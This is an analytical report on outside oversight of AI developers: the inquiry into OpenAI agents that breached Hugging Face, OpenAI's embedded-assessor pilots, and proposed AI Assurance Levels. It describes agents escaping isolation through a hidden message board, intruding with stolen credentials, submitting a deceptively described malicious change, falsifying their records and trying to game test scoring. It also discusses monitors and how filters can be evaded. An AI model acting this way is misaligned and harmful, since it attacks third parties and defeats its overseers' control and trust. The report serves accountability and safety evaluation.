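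The agreement listed seven questions, including which models took part, what the agents' reasoning was, and whether they tried to conceal their actions. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed. This was a fair question, since ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets can't be exploited in the intended way, and agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. But the answer also partly excuses the model, while the agreement left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and whether the company's own investigation and planned fixes were adequate.

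OpenAI also chose the dates the inquiry covered. The agreed period began on 26 June, though nearly all the records the investigators saw date from 7 July or later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) instead gives the period as 7 to 13 July. The inquiry excluded related incidents in May and the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July.

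The investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from the report. That power is far broader than the time-limited redactions on listed grounds that the Forum would accept. In return, the investigators could state on the first page whether OpenAI had removed anything important without a note in the text, and they stated that it hadn't. The redactions they mention include some context about how OpenAI trained and used the main model. OpenAI also allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although the private version had more than 100.

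OpenAI commented on several drafts, and the investigators changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. They stand by their conclusions, but admit they worried that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and say this affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction. This unusually frank admission shows that an evaluator can feel pressure to keep a developer's goodwill even when it charges no fee.

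METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it accepted free credits for running OpenAI's models and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth. Credits can't pay anyone's salary, so METR had no fee to lose by publishing an unwelcome finding. But it depended on OpenAI for the means to do the work, including a tenfold increase in how much text it could process per minute. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a short summary on Redwood's site, Greenblatt (2026) repeats that there was no payment but doesn't mention the credits.

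METR also uses free credits in its wider work. In a post about a security breach of its own, METR (2026) disclosed that a thief had used about $600,000 worth of credits that a model developer had given METR for free.

### The findings and how firm they are

OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but the agents found a place to leave messages, which the investigators call a message board. The table gives the main findings and METR's reservations about them.

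| Finding | Evidence | Reservation |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,200 agents used the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files | Copy of the main board | A small share of messages went through other channels |
| About 700 agents joined the attack | AI search of all the transcripts | The figure is approximate |
| The research model accounted for about 95% of the agents involved and GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, for about 5% | Transcripts | Other models may have played a small part |
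| The main apparent motive was to learn how the test's scoring worked | AI labelling of 100 agents' transcripts | The investigators had no time to inspect the labels in detail |
| Agents rarely reasoned about evading detection by humans | AI search of all the transcripts | Stronger cases may exist |
| At least 96 transcripts contain actions that agents falsified | AI search with follow-up | The true number is probably somewhat higher, though all the known cases were small tests |

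The numbers of agents and messages are the best-supported findings, because the investigators tested whether their records were complete. They had about 285 transcripts from the first two visits, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They took a random sample of messages from the board and tried to find the agent that wrote each one. They could trace only three of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI searched more closely and traced six, and its own larger check suggested that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity.

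On 3 August, the investigators had proposed a broader set of records but offered to proceed without it if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI accepted that offer because collecting everything would have taken much longer. After the second draft, it supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, chosen using a simple search rule that the investigators knew. This time they matched 99 of 100 sampled messages to an agent in the set, and concluded that those agents had produced "well over 95%" of the board's activity. That estimate is reasonable, because if the true share were only 95 per cent, a sample of 100 would have at most one miss about 4 per cent of the time. Parts of many transcripts were still missing, so the records covered a little over 90 per cent of what the agents did on the board.

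The investigators did not learn until their third visit that agents had falsified some of their own records. If the inquiry had ended after the planned two days, they would have published without knowing that some of their evidence was false.

The finding about motive is weaker. An AI agent labelled the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, allowing several motives for each. It found that 97 were interested in the scoring system and 89 in task solutions or other agents' records. When it had to pick one main motive, it picked the scoring system for about 60 per cent and solutions or records for about 30 per cent. The investigators thought the two were often hard to tell apart. The distinction matters to anyone who relies on such tests, because an agent that learns to fool the scoring could spoil many results rather than the one spoiled by stealing an answer.

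The investigators found strong evidence that agents often recognised that their actions were outside the task, though they searched only 10 to 30 transcripts for this. They also searched the whole set and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did.

### AI agents as readers of the evidence

Many of the transcripts ran to several million tokens. Even at one million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts would contain about a billion words, and one person reading full-time at 250 words a minute would need more than 30 years to read them. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents, whose judgement and reliability they rated significantly below those of human researchers. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators could check only part of it.

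Some of the errors went unnoticed for a while. One AI agent left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators expect they missed others.

The choice of model made this a problem of independence as well as accuracy. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to do the reading, and it was one of the two models under investigation. The California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a notice about a state bill on outside testing, understates the connection by describing the model as one from the same family as a model in the attack.

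Goel and colleagues had found that AI judges give higher marks to models similar to themselves. The investigators noticed a related problem in Sol, which often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description. Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators had a second Sol agent review the case, and its assessment was worse. It replied that the first might have overstated the concern, partly because other agents on the board had approved the change.

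METR also concedes that Sol might have lied. The investigators noticed no case of this, but aren't confident that they would have.

As checks, they themselves read many messages and a selection of passages, including some passages chosen at random. To test their reconstructed timeline, they hid about 139,000 known times, one at a time, and estimated each from its neighbours. Half the estimates were within about 12 seconds, but a few were off by hours where known times were scarce. OpenAI also supplied the exact times of 20 actions for comparison.

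These checks support the chronology and the counts much better than claims about motive or deception. The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people is especially open to doubt, because a reader biased towards the agents would tend to produce it. OpenAI staff told the investigators that their own monitoring had found nothing notable so far, but this work was unfinished and was done by the company under investigation.

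A second model could have reread a sample of the transcripts. Using a competitor's model might have meant sending it OpenAI's confidential records, but an open-weight model could have run on OpenAI's own computers. People who hadn't seen Sol's answers could also have labelled the key passages from the 100 transcripts used for the motive finding. METR describes neither check, and the investigators may not have had time for them in their six days on site. They also did much of the writing off site, without access to the transcripts. In one footnote they say they can't tell whether an agent went through with a risky experiment, because they added the story to the report after leaving.

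### OpenAI's own account

OpenAI and the investigators each published a report on 26 August. According to Fortune, OpenAI's was 37 pages long and the investigators' was 91. OpenAI had read and commented on the investigators' drafts and used their work in its own analysis. The investigators hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to confirm its contents.

The two accounts agree that the research model drove most of the attack and that the agents coordinated through a message board, but they emphasize different motives. In its technical report, OpenAI says the agents were trying to solve their assigned tasks and inferred that Hugging Face might hold relevant material, including solutions. The investigators think most were trying to find out how to trick the scoring. Some details also differ. METR writes that an agent found two working Hugging Face credentials on 10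 July, while OpenAI says an agent found 14 that day. They may have counted different things, but nobody was responsible for reconciling the accounts.

OpenAI's report reveals more about the company's own conduct. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed agents using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, and the people on call advised that stopping it was unnecessary. On 5 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal system. OpenAI took the system offline and made some fixes, then resumed the cybersecurity tests on 7 July. It didn't detect further suspicious activity until 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several warning signs and failed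 to act on them.

OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing this. But the independent investigators couldn't check whether the list of warnings was complete or establish why staff had let the run continue, because OpenAI's response was out of scope. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate key findings, but as an adviser to OpenAI.

Training may have taught the agents to look for one another and work together. Each report contains part of this possible explanation, but neither settles it. OpenAI says it trained the research agents while they had an unintended message board and internet access, and one of its researchers told the investigators that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some circumstances. The investigators had no mandate to find out whether this training led to the agents' behavior.

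### What OpenAI had to do next

OpenAI's plan of action includes stricter network controls, regular security testing, monitoring of models' written reasoning, changes to training and more centralised incident response. These measures address weaknesses described in OpenAI's own account. The published terms of the inquiry didn't oblige OpenAI to adopt any of them or to answer the investigators' findings, and mention no right for the investigators to return and check progress.

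A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* criticized OpenAI for imposing very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes in the United States, and wanted the law to require it if companies wouldn't grant it voluntarily. The board can't force an airline to follow its recommendations either, but it can compel companies to hand over evidence, and it decides what to investigate and what its report says.

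The investigators judge the exercise more favorably, calling it "an excellent precedent" and thanking OpenAI for sharing more than a thousand unredacted transcripts while its own investigation was still under way. The third visit supports this view, because OpenAI chose to supply records that greatly improved the report. But it could have refused and let the inquiry end, and another developer could decline to invite anyone at all.

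## Evaluators working inside the company: OpenAI's pilots of 2026

### The promises of September

The Hugging Face investigators arrived after the damage was done and had six days on site. An embedded evaluator works on a developer's premises and in its systems for an agreed period, and can start before anything goes wrong. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to host independent evaluators with employee-level access. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised on 12 September to match him. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Altman promised "employee-like access".

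Until then, outsiders had mostly seen models late. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* says the company has supported independent pre-release tests of early versions starting with GPT-4. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* adds that developers generally called in reviewers only near the end of training, shortly before launch. Reviewers who arrive that late can't watch a fault develop or see how a model behaves while only the company's own staff are using it. They may also need training records to interpret a good result. John Steidley of Palisade Research, which studies AI risks, gives the example of a model that does well on a test of whether it resists being shut down. An outsider needs the training data to find out whether the developer trained the model to pass that test.

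OpenAI set out the work it wanted from outside assessors in a document of 22 September by Lama Ahmad, who leads its dealings with outside safety experts. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that much of the document concerns the safety case, a structured argument that the company is adequately managing an activity's risks. A safety case might claim that employees can use a new model for programming because a monitor reviews everything the model does. Ahmad wanted outsiders to check whether the evidence holds up and whether OpenAI's teams had followed the conditions in the safety case. Developers would get time to fix problems before assessors published them, and could request redactions.

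A week later, on 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The companies agreed to monitor risks, set up internal controls and have outside auditors or evaluators assess whether those controls work. An independent committee of each company's board is supposed to oversee the findings and the response. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who may carry out the assessments, what makes them independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that helped design its controls, agree on a narrow scope and still say it had met the commitment. Desai's own firm sells accredited AI assurance, so stricter rules would probably bring it business. But she is right that two companies could meet the commitment with assessments of very different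 quality.

When OpenAI announced its embedded assessors in November, it cited the accord, ITPro reports. Mowshowitz noticed on his blog, thezvi, that the announcement didn't mention Altman's pledge of "employee-like access". Almost any outside assessment would satisfy the accord, but anyone can check the pledge by comparing the assessors' access with what employees have.

### A trial in the summer

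OpenAI had tried an embedded evaluation before any of these promises. It ran from 21 July to 11 August, starting on the day the company acknowledged its agents' part in the Hugging Face breach. One researcher from METR and one from Redwood examined OpenAI's internal system for monitoring its AI agents for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that goes against the developer's intentions. A Reuters report on CNA says they could read internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI employees escorted them on site, and the devices they worked on never left the premises. The escorts were there because developers worry that evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals.

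The researchers found several weaknesses. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, they couldn't independently disclose the redactions. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they said they hadn't verified this. They examined the system as it stood on or before 21 July, while OpenAI was still expanding it.

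Some of this secrecy is easy to defend, because a detailed account of how to evade a monitor would help anyone trying to do so. UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system* also says that METR and Redwood wanted to learn what giving outsiders deep access might look like, not to make OpenAI's monitoring fully public. But simply stating whether OpenAI had removed anything important would have exposed no weakness. The Hugging Face investigators had the right to make such a statement and did so. Readers of the monitoring summary have to guess, though METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future.

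### The four agreements of November

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model. In the table, reinforcement learning means training a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks, and alignment tests check whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

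| Term | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Whether models try to subvert their developer's control, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Models' internal workings during training |
| Length | Four months | – | Six weeks, from early December | – |
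| Approval of assessors' staff | – | – | OpenAI approves them and may screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest | – |
| Access to OpenAI's employees | People OpenAI selects; Apollo may suggest others | – | Researchers OpenAI has approved | – |
| Payment | – | – | None, but OpenAI provides computing, devices and workspace | – |
| Redaction right | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | – | Intellectual property and other non-public information | – |
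| Disputes | General protocol | General protocol | OpenAI contact, then executives and a board committee | General protocol |
| Publication | Two reports | – | One report, on released models only | Findings as the work progresses, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

"General protocol" refers to the rules OpenAI published for all its embedded assessors, and a dash marks a term that is unconfirmed for that organisation. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI approves the members of the research teams "in many cases", so Transluce is probably not the only organisation whose team members OpenAI approves.

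The pilots allow far more time than the work in the summer did. The three Hugging Face investigators had 18 working days on site between them. If Apollo's six people work full-time for four months, they will spend about 500 working days.

Apollo will examine four claims: that training didn't give models a reason to subvert their controls, that strong tests don't provoke subversion, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* lists what Apollo gets, including relevant code and datasets, records of models' reasoning and rewards in training, and the ability to question checkpoints (versions of a model saved partway through training). OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible or would put security or OpenAI's intellectual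 property at risk, but it agreed not to withhold anything just because it looks bad.

The third claim is the hardest to confirm, because it says that something has never happened. Suppose a model attempts subversion in one internal task out of 10,000, and Apollo reads the records of 3,000 tasks chosen at random. The chance that it sees even one attempt is

1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.26,

so about three times in four it would find nothing. For a 95 per cent chance, it would need about 30,000 records. Software can help search that many, but a search is only useful if it covers the models and periods in which the behaviour occurred. OpenAI limits Apollo's access to agreed claims, particular models and particular periods. A finding of no subversion would apply only within those limits.

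METR's assessment has a narrow scope but more freedom within it. METR can set its own priorities, design its own experiments and study checkpoints, records of the model's attempts at tasks, and the cases that OpenAI's monitors flagged. OpenAI also chose its largest run to date, which lessens the suspicion that it picked one for its clean record. But in October METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment, to find out how badly a developer's agents might plausibly behave, and it also wanted to analyse internal incidents. OpenAI concedes in a footnote that the agreed scope is "less expansive" than that proposal. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still depends on the two sides agreeing what it will cover.

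According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will review whether OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task properly. They can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the models' unedited reasoning. They can also examine selected tests, the documents behind OpenAI's safety cases and a large number of transcripts. OpenAI will decide whether to grant requests for more access, and Transluce will report what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Transluce and OpenAI plan a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would include information on how test results influence decisions to release a model. That would be an important addition, because managers could otherwise disregard the results of a good test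 without anyone finding out.

Goodfire's role is different because its findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety, though Goodfire will publish some. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and he cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. The help may be very valuable, and independence matters less because the work is what the Frontier Model Forum calls supplementation rather than confirmation. Yet OpenAI's one-line description of the programme lists Goodfire among the organisations that will "independently evaluate" its models, even though Goodfire's work doesn't provide outside confirmation that they are safe.

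### What the assessors may tell the public

Apollo's agreement has a rule on attestation, meaning a formal statement by OpenAI that something is true. For example, if an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for a week, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, perhaps from the monitor's logs. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

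The rule has some merit, because engineers misremember things and a report that repeated every remark would be unreliable and unfair to the company. But an investigator can deal with that by looking for a second source, which the rule already allows. The harder case is when the only other evidence lies outside the agreed access. OpenAI could then keep the fact out of the report by refusing both the logs and the attestation. Readers would learn that OpenAI had refused, but perhaps not what the refusal was about.

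Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the agreement. Apollo can also explain how any redactions affect its conclusions, a clear improvement over the summer, when the METR and Redwood researchers had no comparable right. Readers can then discount a conclusion that rests on missing evidence, although they still can't see the evidence.

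Transluce controls what its report says but can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This matters because an unreleased model drove most of the Hugging Face attack. If Transluce found that such a model lied in tests that the public models passed, it could tell OpenAI but not the public. The full, unredacted findings will also go to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can take disagreements over access or redactions to the same committee instead of relying on the managers whose work it is examining, but this is useful only if the committee is willing to overrule them.

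### The Forum's five conditions

Six days after Altman's promise, the AI Evaluator Forum published its letter on embedded evaluators. More than 100 people have signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The letter lists five minimum conditions, and OpenAI's agreements meet some of them much better than others.

The Forum says a developer should embed several organisations with different expertise, and this is the condition OpenAI comes closest to meeting. But the Forum also wants evaluators to be able to report how their conclusions differ. OpenAI gave each of the four evaluators a separate subject, so there may be few conclusions to compare. If METR misses something in the large training run, no other evaluator is looking at the same records.

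The independence condition covers ownership, other significant business, payment and editorial control. Transluce's published terms meet this condition well, except for the bar on internal-only models. Goodfire fits the condition less easily because its main audience is OpenAI's researchers.

OpenAI may ask Transluce to remove any non-public information. This right is much broader than the Forum's short list of grounds for redaction, because nearly everything an embedded evaluator might learn is non-public. Transluce's right to approach the committee directly comes close to the prompt, unfiltered communication with a company's board that the Forum also asks for.

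The Forum wants evaluators to have protection from retaliation, including lawsuits, and funding they can count on after an unflattering report. Transluce's account of its terms describes a route for complaints but no such protection. The agreement for a follow-up in early 2027 isn't final, so OpenAI could drop it if it dislikes the first report. Nothing suggests that OpenAI intends to, but Transluce's staff will write the first report knowing that it could.

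Of these conditions, OpenAI most clearly fails the last, which is access equal to that of the developer's own highly privileged employees. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

The letter offers AEF-1, the Forum's existing standard, as one example of turning such conditions into fixed terms. AEF-1 sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations, whether or not the evaluator works on site. Its clauses on conflicts of interest include the employment check that Bak-Coleman criticised. Evaluators can use the standard as a checklist for disclosure, and Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its pilot. Other early adopters are METR, for a report on the risks of several developers' internal models, and SecureBio, which works on biological risks. AEF-1 can make evaluations easier to compare, but it binds a developer only if the developer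 accepts its terms. The letter concedes that embedded evaluators will need far more work on standards.

### The dispute over "employee-like"

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to OpenAI employees. She considers interviews important because employees "help you find your blind spots", and it is hard to ask for a record without knowing it exists. If someone OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. None of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

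Mother Jones objects that a truly independent investigation wouldn't give OpenAI the final say over much of what the assessors examine, or let it set different terms for each of them. The magazine discloses its own conflict of interest, which is that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI. Different terms can be reasonable, because a team that studies a training run needs different records from one that reviews tests, but they make it harder for the assessors to insist on a common minimum.

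Mowshowitz thinks the largest gap is that none of the four organisations will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Ahmad's September document had asked for a similar check on whether teams had followed the conditions in a safety case. An evaluator who finds that a test is sound still can't tell whether anyone ran it before the last release. Mowshowitz does think OpenAI chose the four well, and he welcomes the pilots because nobody forced the company to run them.

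OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships and share what it learns. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. On X, Ahmad said OpenAI was giving the assessors "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models" its researchers use.

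No settled standard for embedding exists, but Altman's promise didn't depend on one. A company may reasonably start with a small trial before opening its systems further. Still, OpenAI already knows what it lets an employee in a comparable job see, and it could have published a list of how the evaluators' access differs, with the reason for each difference. A dated plan for removing those differences would also make it possible to check the promise of deeper access. The agreement with Transluce comes closest, with its follow-up in early 2027, but the two sides haven't settled the details.

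### Three dismissals

An employee who speaks to an evaluator takes a risk that the evaluator doesn't share. Around the end of September, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026) quotes a company statement of 1 October that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The article also reports an allegation that they had shared confidential material with an outside AI safety organisation.

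Korbak had been METR's main technical contact at OpenAI during the Hugging Face inquiry. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company had told him in person, without giving details, that it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said the company had told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. In a letter of 8 October to OpenAI's oversight bodies, the three fired researchers also denied being the source of a press article about security concerns over the company's latest model, as Geo News' *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for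 violating sensitive information policy* (2026) reports. They wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI responded the next day in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It said it dismissed the researchers because a "thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter describes. The company said that it had never fired anyone for raising concerns, and that it would not discuss the details because it generally keeps employment matters private.

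Outsiders can't tell which account is right. OpenAI may have evidence that the three passed on material METR had no right to see, and a company must be able to dismiss people for that. OpenAI may equally have punished them for being too frank. Korbak's worst fear was that OpenAI would use the firings as a pretext to pull back from METR. The new agreement that OpenAI signed with METR in November counts against that, although METR got less than it had asked for.

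Whoever is right, an employee who knows only that a colleague lost his job over his contact with METR, and not what he did wrong, can't tell what is safe to say, so the cautious choice is to say little. Mowshowitz thinks the limits on conversations in the November agreements could add to the chilling effect of the firings.

A list of approved employees might help, because those on it would have written proof that the company wanted them to talk. But managers would also know whom to suspect if something unwelcome appeared in a report. Clear written rules on which subjects employees may discuss would reduce both the risk of leaks and employees' fear of talking. So would a guarantee against dismissal for honest answers within those rules. The Forum asks for candid one-on-one conversations with staff, but its condition on retaliation covers evaluators and not the employees they speak to, who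 are unlikely to be candid without protection.

Balesni also says, in an account quoted by Mowshowitz, that in the week he left he saw outside auditors bargaining with OpenAI for small improvements in access and scope. He asked colleagues why this was happening, since Altman had already publicly promised employee-like access. He says nobody had a good answer.

### Evaluators' money and interests

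Transluce and its staff accept no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, and Transluce has its own independence and transparency policy. But it also plans a larger programme of embedding evaluators with AI developers, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies that would have to grant it access.

METR, which depends on donations, appealed for funding in its *november 2025 progress report* (2025) and estimated that each of its main lines of work could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026. An organisation that relies on donors may struggle to staff long assessments at several companies at once, which is partly why free computing from developers is attractive. Bak-Coleman's objection that many donors have links to the AI industry also applies to this way of funding evaluators.

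Apollo has worked with OpenAI before, including on stress tests of training that OpenAI designed to prevent scheming. Its staff therefore know the company's methods well, but they may find it awkward to report that such training failed. Apollo also offers a monitoring product called Watcher. If a developer became a customer, the question would arise whether Apollo had other significant business with a company it evaluates.

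OpenAI's general protocol has a section on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cooling-off periods, which limit where people may work for a while after an assignment. A cooling-off period can protect OpenAI's secrets by keeping an evaluator from going straight to a rival. For the public, a restriction on going to work for OpenAI itself would matter more, since an evaluator who hopes for a job there has a reason to write a gentler report.

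### Other developers, and the reports of December

Anthropic made the first pledge, but TecnoAndroid wrote in November that OpenAI seemed to be the first company to act on the idea. More companies' leaders have supported it publicly than have put it into practice. The Forum's letter links to posts by Amodei, Altman, Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft as calls for embedding outside evaluators. These social media posts contain no terms about access or publication, so none is an agreement of the kind OpenAI signed.

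Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had accepted a weaker form of outside examination earlier in the year. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and non-public information about what the models could do and how the company used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved which non-public information it could disclose, and METR then wrote a public report. METR examined each company as a whole and designed the exercise to be repeated regularly, regardless of product launches. This covers more of the industry than OpenAI's pilots and lets readers compare companies. But METR depended largely on what the companies chose to tell it, whereas an evaluator on site has more chance to come across something the company didn't mention.

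Outside work at Anthropic has continued since then. NPR links to a METR assessment of 5 November on how much Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own research. The assessment has prompted concern about how close the leading companies are to building AI that can create more powerful AI on its own, and some people in the field have called for new regulation in response.

According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (4 December 2026), Apollo complained publicly that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot assignment. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Apollo had previously said that the pilot's terms fell short of its own standard for a credible embedded evaluation, and researchers at Nightingale thought the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive result. EconoTimes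 is a minor outlet, and its article includes no response from OpenAI to Meinke's remark, so the extent of the narrowing is uncertain. The complaint shows that Apollo was able to use its right to describe the pilot's limits. It became public with most of the four-month pilot remaining, early enough for OpenAI to widen access before Apollo writes its conclusions.

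## A proposed scale for audits: the AI Assurance Levels

Apollo and Transluce will both publish reports on OpenAI, but the two auditors have different subjects, access and amounts of time, so readers can't easily tell how far to rely on each report. In January 2026, Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, and 47 co-authors proposed a common scale for this, with four steps called AI Assurance Levels, or AALs (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). At higher levels, the auditor checks more and takes less on trust.

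### What an audit has to cover

Brundage and colleagues want frontier AI audits to verify a developer's claims and evaluate its practices against standards, using deep but secure access to non-public information. "Frontier AI" here means general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best in general ability.

Evaluating a developer against standards stops it from passing an audit by claiming very little. If a company says only that it thought about safety before a launch, an auditor can confirm this, but the public learns almost nothing. However, the paper proposing the levels acknowledges that no detailed criteria are generally accepted yet, and that existing laws mostly require a company to have a safety policy without specifying much of its content. For now, an auditor has to combine laws, international standards, industry practice and the company's own promises.

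The proposed audits cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and harms such as users' emotional dependence on AI. The paper compares this list with 300 recent entries in the AI Incident Database and finds that the only incidents outside it either didn't involve frontier AI or didn't cause very significant harm. The proposal deliberately leaves out gradual changes to society, such as people losing skills that they hand over to AI.

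They also want auditors to judge the company as a whole, because an accurate audit of one product can still mislead, which they call an abstraction error. Suppose an auditor correctly finds that a company's chatbot has an excellent weapons filter. The company may also run research models with no filter, which the auditor never saw, or it may loosen the chatbot's filter a week after the audit. An AI agent may split a dangerous job into steps that each look harmless to the filter. A thief who copies the model's weights from a badly guarded server can run the model without any filter. None of this would make the auditor's finding about the chatbot false. Similarly, an audit limited to OpenAI's public products would have missed the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

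Auditors need to examine a company's computing hardware and decision-making as well as its models. They should know who can approve a release, how the company responds to incidents, and what its chips are doing. If a company can't account for some of its computing power, it may not fully understand its own activities, or it may be hiding some of them.

### The four levels

At AAL-1, or limited assurance, an auditor typically spends between a few weeks and a few months on one system. The auditor can query several versions of the model, read its written reasoning, switch the safety classifiers on and off, see some internal documents, and interview a few key staff. For most other things, including how the company trained the model, the auditor relies on the company's formal statements. The conclusion should therefore be narrow, for instance that three weeks of testing found no evidence that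 the model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. The auditor can't say whether the company does what its documents describe or whether other models exist. Brundage and colleagues admit that some other fields wouldn't call this an audit. They regard as one of the first examples of AAL-1 METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models.

An AAL-2 (moderate assurance) audit takes at least several months and covers the company's wider practices as well as one or more systems. The auditor can remove every safeguard, sample the training and testing logs, and read safety cases, records of release decisions and information about past incidents. It interviews staff in several departments to check whether people follow the written procedures. It also repeats some of the company's own tests and checks that the model it examined is the one customers use. At this level,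 the auditor's conclusions rest mainly on evidence it has gathered itself. It could report, for example, that it reproduced the company's results and that the company followed its own release rule for this launch. The audit should catch carelessness and selective reporting, but the auditor still assumes that its samples are representative and that nobody is actively deceiving it.

An AAL-3 audit provides high assurance and lasts for years. The lead auditor and its subcontractors can examine any system or decision, including model weights and training data, and have continuous access to internal messages about safety. They review major training runs and launches as they happen, and the certification drops automatically if something important changes. The auditor could say that it sees every major training run and that computing records rule out any undisclosed run above an agreed size. The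 audit takes very little on the company's word, but it assumes that its monitoring works and that at least one of the auditors is honest and competent. Someone who thought the company would exploit any chance to cheat still wouldn't rely on this audit when the stakes were very high.

AAL-4, very high assurance, aims for deception-resilient verification, meaning checks that should give the right answer even if a rich and determined company is trying to defeat them. Several independently selected teams make unannounced inspections. Chips produce cryptographically signed evidence of what they are running, and inspectors take some chips apart to look for tampering. Employees can earn a bounty for reporting computing power that the company hasn't accounted for. The authors call this standard "treaty-grade" and think it may be necessary for checking an agreement on AI safety between the United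 States and China. They accept that a new method of evasion could still succeed.

### One claim at each level

Suppose a developer claims that its filter blocks at least 95 per cent of requests for help with biological weapons across all its products. An auditor couldn't test the claim if it left out the share of requests blocked or the products covered. The table uses invented results to show what each level might add.

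| Level | Added evidence | Possible finding | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | 300 forbidden requests, sent with the filter on and then off | The filter blocked 294 requests, and the model answered most of them without it | Other products may have a weaker filter or none |
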